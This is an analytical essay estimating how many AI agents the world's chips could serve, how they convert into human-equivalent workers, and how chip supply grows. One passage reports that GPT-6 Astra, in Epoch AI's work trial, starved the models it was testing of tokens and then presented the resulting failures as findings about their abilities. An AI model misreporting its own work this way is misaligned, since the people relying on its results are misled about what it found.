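All three figures are capacities, which assume that every rack sold is switched on, fully loaded and serving users, with none left for training or research. They also depend on how fast each instance runs. At 60 tokens a second instead of 35, the same output would supply about 40% fewer instances, and the true loss would be larger because faster service lowers a chip's total output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, describes much faster instances. In late 2027, a leading company runs about a million copies of its best AI, each at about 500 words a second. Together they would produce enough output for 19 million instances at 35 tokens a second.

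A simpler method is to divide the chips' peak speed by two operations per active weight, as the argument from training chips does. For the same 48,000 racks, this gives about 660 billion tokens a second, or 19 billion instances. That is 33 times the ceiling for short requests and about 1,300 times the ceiling for requests of 128,000 tokens. This method leaves out the input and attention, which both grow with the context, and the gap between peak and achieved speed.

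Peak speed is also a poor guide for extending the estimate to other chips, because older chips are worse at serving agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. The GB200 and GB300 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so scaling by peak speed would multiply the ceilings by 2.5. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that also takes account of memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the index, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, had 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its estimated capacity for serving agents. Per unit of peak computing power, a Blackwell chip could serve about 2.7 times as many agents as the average of the rest. If that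 ratio also held at the end of 2025, including all the other chips would multiply the ceiling for agents by about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

### Why long contexts cut the number so sharply

Increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, a factor of 16, reduces the number of instances fortyfold. The arithmetic for the weights grows in proportion to input length, so it also rises by a factor of 16. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the length, by a factor of 256. Attention is a small part of the work at 8,000 tokens, so the total grows by much less than a factor of 256. Between 8,000 and 25,000 tokens, the work per request is still nearly proportional to length, since the input triples and the number of instances falls by a factor of 3.3. Between 25,000 and 128,000 tokens, the input grows fivefold and the number of instances falls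 twelvefold.

The average request length isn't enough to estimate how many tokens the chips could produce, because computing time rises faster than length. Suppose 86% of requests have 8,000 input tokens and 14% have 128,000, for an average of about 25,000. According to Epoch AI's results, the chips could produce 3.1 billion output tokens a second for this mix, about half of the 6 billion they could produce if every request had 25,000 input tokens. The long requests would take up nearly 90% of the computing time.

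Agents' requests do vary this much. They range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, according to an NVIDIA blog post. Artificial Analysis says coding agents routinely have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and the median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions was longer than any of the three cases in the table. For coding agents, the ceiling of 14 million is therefore more accurate than the ceiling of 570 million, at least as Epoch AI did the calculation.

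That form is too pessimistic about agents in one respect. For simplicity, Epoch AI modelled each request as a single turn, in which the rack processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. In the agent benchmark by Quilici and colleagues, however, more than 95% of the input was already in the KV cache. With a cached context, the compute-heavy prefill nearly disappears and memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

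Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. At 35 tokens a second, each decode step can last 28.6 milliseconds. The fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds, and reading the weights at 30% of peak bandwidth takes about 3. In the remaining 21 milliseconds or so, the rack can read 3.6 terabytes of cache. The cache for 128,000 tokens is about 4.5 gigabytes, so the rack can serve about 800 instances. The 48,000 racks could serve about 38 million, nearly three times as many as in the single-turn calculation. Speculative decoding would raise the number further.

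The index described by Li uses a request of this kind. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. On this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, although the GB300's advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller.

### The memory that waiting agents hold

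SemiAnalysis points out that the caches of waiting agents compete for space in HBM and in the slower memory that operators can move them to. A calculation that counts only the requests in progress leaves out this demand for memory.

After loading the weights of Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack has about 12.9 terabytes of HBM left, enough for about 2,900 contexts of 128,000 tokens. If one agent in six is writing at any moment, roughly the share inferred from Anthropic's figures for its internal platform, a rack with that many open sessions would have only about 480 instances running. It has the bandwidth for 800, so it would run out of memory first, and a calculation from bandwidth alone would overstate the number of running instances by two thirds. A GB300 rack has room for about 4,500 contexts, so about 750 instances would be running, and the rack would reach its memory and bandwidth limits at almost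 the same point.

Operators can free up HBM by moving waiting agents' caches elsewhere. If they instead deleted the caches and rebuilt them at every step, the limit would return to roughly the single-turn ceiling of 14 million instances.

### The chips shipped through 2027

Epoch AI's October 2026 report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, covers future hardware and focuses on agents. Epoch AI's summary page, *Economic impact of AI*, gives the report's estimate as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models (the most capable available), or billions running efficient open models. The top of the frontier range is almost the same as the May ceiling for requests of 25,000 tokens, but this is a coincidence, since the two estimates use different chips, models and methods.

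The calculation starts from memory. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain that high-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck in making AI chips, so projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 show how many chips manufacturers could make. The report expresses these as GB300-equivalents, a unit based on the GB300 instead of the H100. It then multiplies:

> agents = GB300-equivalent chips × concurrent agents per chip

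Memory is a sensible starting point because nearly all of it goes into AI chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025. Memory also determines how many agents' caches a chip can hold, so an error in converting memory into chips matters less than it would if the estimate were based on arithmetic speed.

The number of agents per chip comes from serving benchmarks and from the cost of an hour of an agent's work. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs more and more recorded agent sessions on a system until it can no longer meet a set speed and a set waiting time for the first token. It counts only periods in which all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds, so the result reflects the load the system can sustain. Such benchmarks avoid most of the assumptions in the May model because they include real software,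 caching and tool calls. But outsiders can't run closed models on their own hardware, so for those models the report presumably infers how much hardware an agent uses from what an hour of its work costs.

For the open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye estimate that the same projected hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. They define an agent as one continuously running session, so the total can include agents that are waiting for a tool.

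They also convert the agents into working hours. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees work. The frontier range is therefore equivalent to the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek estimate is equivalent to the hours of 8 billion. The United States, by comparison, has about 100 million knowledge workers. The conversion doesn't account for how quickly or how well the agents work.

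The number of chips behind these totals can be roughly inferred from a test in which Quilici and colleagues nearly filled the memory of one B300 server with 384 DeepSeek V4 Pro sessions. If the server had the usual eight chips, each chip held 48 sessions, and 1.9 billion agents would need about 40 million chips. With that many chips, the frontier estimate is one to four agents per chip. The May model gives four per chip for Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token requests, so the two estimates are at least of the same order of magnitude when contexts are long.

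Like the May ceilings, the October figures are capacities. They count hardware that mostly doesn't exist yet, and Li and Bye note that datacentre construction could delay its use. The estimate is also based on all of the hardware running agents. To estimate the agents' potential revenue, Li and Bye make what they call a conservative assumption, that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. On that assumption, 7 to 34 million frontier agents would be working for customers.

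At current prices, those agents would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the lower revenue goes with the lower number of agents, each agent would bring in about $45 an hour at the low end and $18 at the high end. Peter Steinberger's 100 coding agents, which used $1.3 million of tokens in 30 days, also cost about $18 an hour each, so the estimate with more agents is consistent with at least one heavy user's bill. The total revenue is harder to believe, because leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year and, even if that continues, will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Either prices will have to fall or much of this capacity won't be earning money from customers.

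### Closed models and open models

In the October estimate, the same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on frontier models. An estimate that applied an open model's hardware needs to the closed models behind Claude Code or Codex could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

The May ceilings have this weakness because they are for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI says little is known about the architecture of closed models, but prices give a rough indication of what they cost to serve. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve. If the extra cost is all for hardware, the three ceilings fall to about 150 million,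 46 million and 4 million instances.

This estimate is a guess that relies on another guess. Two models with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of hardware, depending on how many weights each token uses, how far the model compresses its cache and how many bits it uses for each number. The same chips could run far fewer long-context agents on a closed model without Kimi's compressed cache, even if that model were no larger. A company may also have found ways to use less hardware that it hasn't published.

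Even for open models, calculated capacity can be well above what a system delivers. When Epoch AI checked its index against Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput the index predicted, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Software for running a new model often improves after the model's release, so the gap may narrow.

The estimate of 1.9 billion is not a strict maximum either, because Li and Bye derive it from their central assumption about hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion agents the upper bound, but more memory, or a model that needs fewer resources to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro, would raise the number. The number of copies that would fit does not show how much useful work such a model could do.

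## Converting instances into human-equivalent workers

While running, an instance that spends two seconds summarising a search result counts the same as one that spends an afternoon repairing a payment system. Estimating how much work a number of instances can do requires a rate for converting tokens into human working time, and nobody has a reliable one. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried two rates that differ by a factor of 3 to 33, and combined them to estimate that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million human-equivalent workers.

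A simpler approach is to count each stream as one worker. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on a personal blog, does this for streams that write 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It estimates that the world's chips could support 6.8 million such streams in early 2026. But the post also estimates that a stream does the work of 10 to 100 people when it writes code or documents, and of one person or less when it clicks through ordinary office software. The 6.8 million streams could therefore do the work of anywhere from fewer than 6.8 million people to 680 million, depending on the task.

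### From OpenAI's tokens to 7 million workers

Epoch AI first used two methods to estimate how many tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, handled each day.

One way to estimate how many tokens OpenAI processes a day is to start from its hardware. Using press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assumed that 44% of them, or about 480,000, were running models rather than training them. At peak speed, those chips could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed that they achieve 5 to 30% of their peak, which leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's size, so Epoch AI guessed that each token uses 50 to 300 billion weights and therefore takes 100 to 600 billion operations. That gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

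Epoch AI's other method estimated daily tokens from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added 25% for the API, for a total of 20 trillion.

Epoch AI combined an estimate based on hardware with one based on messages and got a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day, although strictly the first measures capacity and the second measures use.

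To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first assumed that humans think at 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that is about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal in value to a token of human thought, which could be badly wrong in either direction. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought, but it may need many more than a human to find a bug.

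The other conversion compares the tokens a model uses on a task with the time a person takes to do it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks for which it knows how long a human programmer takes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program. At that rate, GPT-5 would use 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours of human work, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

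Epoch AI combined these approaches into a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer (2.1 million people) but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce.

The division also seems to mix input and output tokens. Processing an input token takes a chip about as much arithmetic as generating an output token, so a total calculated from OpenAI's chips includes input. The METR figures appear to be for output, since Epoch AI prices them at the output rate. The highest estimate of instances worldwide uses a ratio of eight input tokens to each output token. If the same ratio applied to the 19 trillion tokens, the METR method would give only 270,000 to 2.7 million workers.

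### Comparing chips with brains

Some earlier estimates divided a stock of computing power by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or nearly 10²⁰ a day, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger.

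The two methods disagree because language models seem to need much less arithmetic than a brain to produce words at the same pace. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 8 tokens a second. On Epoch AI's assumptions, GPT-5 needs roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second to write at that speed, which is 200 to 1,200 times fewer than the 10¹⁵ assumed for the brain. The brain method would be right only if an AI needed as many operations as a person to do the same work. There is little evidence for that, and estimates of the brain's operations per second are also very uncertain.

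### What one stream is worth

The same yardsticks apply to a single instance. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second without a break produces about 3 million tokens in 24 hours.

| Yardstick | Tokens per human workday | Workdays from one stream in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 13 |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 3.8 |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 0.4 |

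Some of the stream's advantage comes from running 24 hours a day, the equivalent of three working days. If it ran for only eight hours, it would be worth between about 0.1 and 4 workers. An agent would also spend part of the day waiting for tools, which lowers the figures further.

At the same conversion rates, the 3.5 to 16 million instances inferred from global token traffic in early 2026 would amount to 1.3 million to 200 million human workers. Most of that range comes from the conversion rates rather than the instance count.

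The conversion can depend heavily on one assumption, as the hypothetical agent that fixed the payment page shows. At 35 tokens a second, the agent and its helpers would write about 100,000 tokens in their hour of work. At GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, that many tokens would do the work a programmer does in six minutes to an hour. The example assumed that the repair would have taken a programmer four hours, so the agent and its helpers would have to use at most a quarter of the tokens GPT-5 would need for the same work.

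Newer models may use fewer tokens per task, but not all of them do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index of model ability in November 2026, but it wrote 275 million tokens to complete the tests. That was almost four times the median for competing systems, and each task took 45 minutes on average, according to O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026). At equal writing speed, a stream of Fable 5.2 would therefore finish about a quarter as many of these tasks in a day as a typical rival, though it would do them better. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on an in-house test of professional work while writing 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). At the same speed, one stream could then finish about 28% more tasks.

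A rate taken from GPT-5 in 2025 is thus probably out of date. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that pace, a fixed budget buys about 13 times as much of the same work after a year. This doesn't give a new exchange rate, because cost can fall without any change in the number of tokens.

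METR's tasks may also make the models look more capable than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a blog post based on data about how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can grade them. Real work is messier, and the post says METR's results overstate the length of research task that an AI can complete. If so, a model may need more tokens for an hour of ordinary work than for an hour of METR's tasks. The tokens used in failed attempts should count too. A model that succeeds half the time, and uses as many tokens when it fails as when it succeeds, needs twice as many tokens per finished task as a single successful run uses.

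### Many slow instances or fewer fast ones

Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate does not fully account for how fast the models run. An operator can use the same chips to run many slow instances or fewer fast ones, and the choice changes both the number of instances and how much work they can finish by a deadline.

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) modelled this choice. For example, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. At two bytes each, the weights fill 140 gigabytes, and an H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read them from memory. Even if one H100 could hold them all, it could write at most 24 tokens a second for each user.

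Splitting the weights among several chips shortens the reading time because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips must then combine their partial results about four times in every layer of the model, and these exchanges take longer when more chips take part. With small enough batches, Erdil's simplest version of the trade-off is:

> seconds per token = weight bytes ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

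With 26 chips, Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, spends 1.6 milliseconds per token reading its weights and 2.6 exchanging data between chips, so each user gets about 235 tokens a second. With 100 chips, reading takes 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges take nearly 6, and the speed drops to about 160. Speed peaks at about 26 chips, and adding more of the same kind does not raise it.

Larger models have lower maximum speeds. Erdil's figures for the H100 range from 966 tokens a second for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to 56 for GPT-4, whose design he took from an outside estimate. As a rule of thumb, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, at least for models that use all their weights for every token. A model ten times as large therefore generates text at about a third of the speed.

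In this simple version, running at top speed takes only about three times as much chip time per token as running at the lowest cost. Erdil considers this ratio unrealistically low because the simple version leaves out limits on how much data the network between the chips can carry. Network traffic grows with batch size, so operators who want speed have to serve smaller batches, and each reading of the weights then produces fewer tokens.

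The number of instances per chip fell much more sharply with speed in SemiAnalysis' measurements of Kimi models on the GB200, which work out at about 140 instances per chip at 64 tokens a second but only about 5 at 141 tokens a second.

Customers can sometimes buy speed on better terms. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the model, calls this "a remarkably good deal". If the price reflects the chip time used, hardware that runs 100 instances at normal speed could run 20 at the higher speed, and those 20 would produce half as many tokens in total as the 100. But the price may not reflect chip time, because Anthropic could be taking a lower margin on the fast service or running the normal one well above its cheapest speed.

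Slow instances always supply more human-equivalent workers when measured in tokens, but anyone waiting for a result may still prefer fast ones. A job that takes a single stream ten hours of continuous writing would take four hours at 2.5 times the speed, whereas adding slow streams would help only if the job can be split up. For the same reason, a forecast such as AI 2027's, with about a million very fast copies, can't be compared with a count of ordinary instances until both are converted into tokens, and even then the fast copies can do things the slow ones can't.

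### Whether the instances can replace people

All these conversions assume that a unit of AI output can replace a unit of human output. Epoch AI has tested that assumption on its own staff's work. When one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job in February 2026, the models failed every task. Epoch AI then ran a larger trial of six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee.

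In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

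The result was the same for the next generation of models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the top scores on Epoch AI's general capability index.

The trial covers a single research institute, which is a small sample. It also becomes harder as models improve, because Epoch AI removes tasks they have mastered, so the results will continue to show models failing the tasks that remain. Before the October round, for example, the institute dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. It now partly automates that step in its daily work.

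Still, the failures matter to anyone who wants to count 7 million AI workers as 7 million people. If a job takes 40 hours a week and AI can do 32 of them, the other eight still need a person, so even an unlimited supply of AI workers could raise that person's output at most fivefold. If checking the AI's work takes another eight hours, the limit falls to two and a half times. More capable instances might raise it.

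*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, a newsletter on using AI, takes a more favourable view of the models. It judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. But it also points out that most jobs include much else, such as dealing with other people.

### When a million researchers get in each other's way

Even if each instance could do a whole job, doubling the number of instances might not double their output. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, makes this argument about research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because making the same discovery twice is no better than making it once.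 He concludes that more researchers speed up progress only as far as people or machines can divide the work into different useful tasks and recombine the results.

One limit is that some steps have to wait for others. To make a robot factory more productive, an engineer has to find a possible improvement, put it in place and test it, probably several times, and a million engineers could not do this in ten minutes. In AI research, training runs consist partly of computations that depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment much shorter. When steps have to happen in order, a few fast instances could be worth more than many slow ones, although a faster model wouldn't shorten the experiments it has to wait for.

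The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million useful things to do, and each has to learn what the others have found. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He represents this with a ceiling on the number of researchers who can work together productively, which rises as coordination methods improve. If the ceiling were 50,000, 7 million AI researchers would contribute no more than 50,000 would. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, progress accelerates as in the standard economic models of automated research. If it rises more slowly, runaway growth can still happen later. If it rises even more slowly, progress would be faster than before but no longer accelerating.

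Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people because new instances can start with the same knowledge and share their code and logs instantly. With the right training, they might also think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when the extra agents begin to duplicate work.

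Anthropic has published an example at roughly the right scale, though it wasn't a controlled experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Anthropic says the model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage and login screen. If 1,000 subagents ran throughout, their combined running time was 192,000 hours, which is what one person works in about a century.

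That is good evidence that a model can keep a large group of subagents busy on one project. But nobody has reported what 100 subagents would have done in the same eight days, so how much the other 900 added is unknown. An operating system is also easier to split into known parts than most research problems.

The objection is much weaker for routine work. Two instances that answer different customers' questions do twice as much as one, because their work doesn't need to be recombined. A figure of 7 million workers is easier to accept for many separate tasks than for one research programme, but such a number would matter most in AI research. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI developers at only around 10,000.

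### Why the count still has a use

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers measures how much work the hardware could do on tasks that AI can already perform, not how many jobs AI could take over. The savings on those tasks are large. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while the tokens for GPT-5 to do the same task cost $1 to $10. People have begun to act on that difference. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

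As AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, the same number of human-equivalent workers covers more of the economy. The Remote Labor Index tracks this with 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. An AI's score is the share of projects where human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By 10 November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news article *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

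This is consistent with Epoch AI's trial, in which the models had to match the standards of one office. The index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and months-long projects, so 41% of its projects is much less than 41% of all remote work.

The index also allows a rough conversion that doesn't use tokens. The projects took people 29 hours on average, or about 3.6 working days, and an agent has up to 24 hours for each. If Fable 5.2 always used the full time and its successes were of average length, each day of running would yield acceptable work equal to about 1.5 human working days. It probably often finishes sooner, which would raise the figure, but the figure should be lower if it succeeds mainly on the shorter projects. The estimate also leaves out the time a client would spend identifying the 59% of projects that fell short.

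## Measuring the growth of chip supply

Nobody publishes a worldwide total of AI chips, so analysts estimate it from company accounts. By Epoch AI's figures, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and at current growth rates the total passed 40 million in autumn 2026. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Capacity to serve agents has grown faster, but it may not continue to do so.

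### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from them every quarter but rarely says how many it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to get from one to the other. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides:

> chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price per chip

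For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in late January 2025. Epoch AI thinks the average price of the main Blackwell chip, the B200, was between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000 each, that is about 300,000 chips. Roughly two thirds of Nvidia's quarter fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of them count toward the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's database lists 201,198 chips for that calendar quarter, or about 508,000 H100-equivalents, because a B200 has 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100.

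Price is the hardest input to estimate. Reported H100 prices for 2023 and 2024 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover only the chip and others include its share of a complete server. Epoch AI assumes that the average price fell from about $31,000 in 2023 to about $26,000 in 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Using Huang's numbers instead would remove 300,000 H100-equivalents for Hopper and add about 1.2 million for Blackwell, a net change of about 5% of the world total at the time. The model's method therefore seems to work well for Nvidia.

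Other companies disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom in total, then estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon's chips and on analysts' estimates of volume for Huawei's.

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Amazon figures, but they affect the total less than Nvidia's do. In the database, Amazon's chips make up about 10% of the computing power sold in 2025 and Huawei's about 4%. If the Amazon figure were 50% too high or too low, the year's total would change by only about 5%.

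Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The database is meant to count chips once they have reached the buyer and are ready to install or use, which can be well before a datacentre switches them on. It also does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but this makes little difference so far because chips from 2024 and 2025 account for more than 90% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

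### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

The total stock is the sum of the database's quarterly figures. The figures before 2024 cover only Nvidia and Google, so they are slightly too low.

| Year | H100-equivalents sold | Total sold by year's end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 0.3 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | 4.4-fold |
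| 2025 | about 13.5 million | about 20 million | 3-fold |

The row for 2025 assumes that fourth-quarter sales matched the third quarter's 3.9 million, because the database's January 2026 edition stops partway through the fourth quarter, with a total of 18 million. On that assumption, the total reached about 20 million.

Other figures support this. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, which gives 21 million. The 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by then are equivalent to about 8.6 million H100s and made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, which again implies a total of about 21 million. The Decoder's early January report of just over 15 million probably used data that ended in the autumn, since the database's total for the end of September is 16.5 million.

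Sales and the stock grow at different rates, and it is easy to confuse them. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power sold per quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips, sales grew about sixfold. The growth of the stock depends on how large sales are compared with what the world already has:

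> growth of the stock over a year = 1 + sales during the year ÷ stock at the start

The stock was only 1.6 million at the start of 2024, so that year's sales of 5.3 million multiplied it by 4.4. Sales in 2025 were about 2.5 times as large, but the stock started the year more than four times as large, so it only tripled. It grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate.

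The stock also keeps growing after sales level off. If sales held at 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter, roughly where the trend puts them in late 2026, a stock of 50 million would still grow by 80% over the following year.

The database puts the stock at 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and 2.6-fold growth would bring it to about 33 million by mid-2026. On the 2.5-fold trend, the third quarter would add nearly 10 million, for a total of about 43 million by the end of September and a little over 50 million by the end of the year. These totals are approximate because they combine two editions of the data with a trend line. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power it had shipped the quarter before. That would be about a fifth of the computing power added in the third quarter.

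Projections further ahead depend on the growth rate chosen, and Epoch AI has published two, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold a year. It got the higher rate in January 2026 by fitting a single trend to all sales since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That trend includes the surge of 2023, which is unlikely to be repeated. Over two years, quarterly sales would grow about 11-fold at the higher rate and about 6-fold at the lower.

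The lower rate is the better guide, and even that may be too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, although the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its quarter to July 2026.

### Whether memory bandwidth grows faster

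Memory bandwidth often limits how fast chips can generate text, so Epoch AI has also estimated the total bandwidth of the AI chips sold by multiplying the number of each model by its bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has faster memory and 76% more of it. Epoch AI estimated the H200's share over time from six pieces of evidence, including press reports on when mass production began and Huang's total of 4 million Hopper chips. Its estimate of total bandwidth ranged from 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, and its estimate of annual growth from 4-fold to 4.5-fold, depending on which versions of other chips it assumed had sold.

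That rate isn't directly comparable with the slower 2.5-fold growth in computing power, because the bandwidth series appears to be cumulative. Its total of around 70 million terabytes a second is several times what one quarter's chips could provide. The stock of H100-equivalents also grew about fourfold a year, from 0.3 million at the end of 2022 to 20 million at the end of 2025.

The totals also roughly match. It would take about 21 million H100s to provide a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and 20 million to match the world's arithmetic speed. A single GB200 also has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 2.4 times its bandwidth. So there is little sign that bandwidth has been outgrowing arithmetic speed in recent years.

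Over a longer period, memory bandwidth per chip has doubled about every 4.1 years, while arithmetic speed has doubled every 2.3 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. If that pattern returned, H100-equivalents would overstate how fast the number of instances could grow.

### Why capacity to serve agents has grown faster

The Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in November 2026, estimates how many agent requests with 262,000 cached tokens a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, by this measure, the capacity of all the chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1). Peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period.

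A GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on the index but only 2.5 times its peak 8-bit speed. Memory size, links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic help explain the difference.

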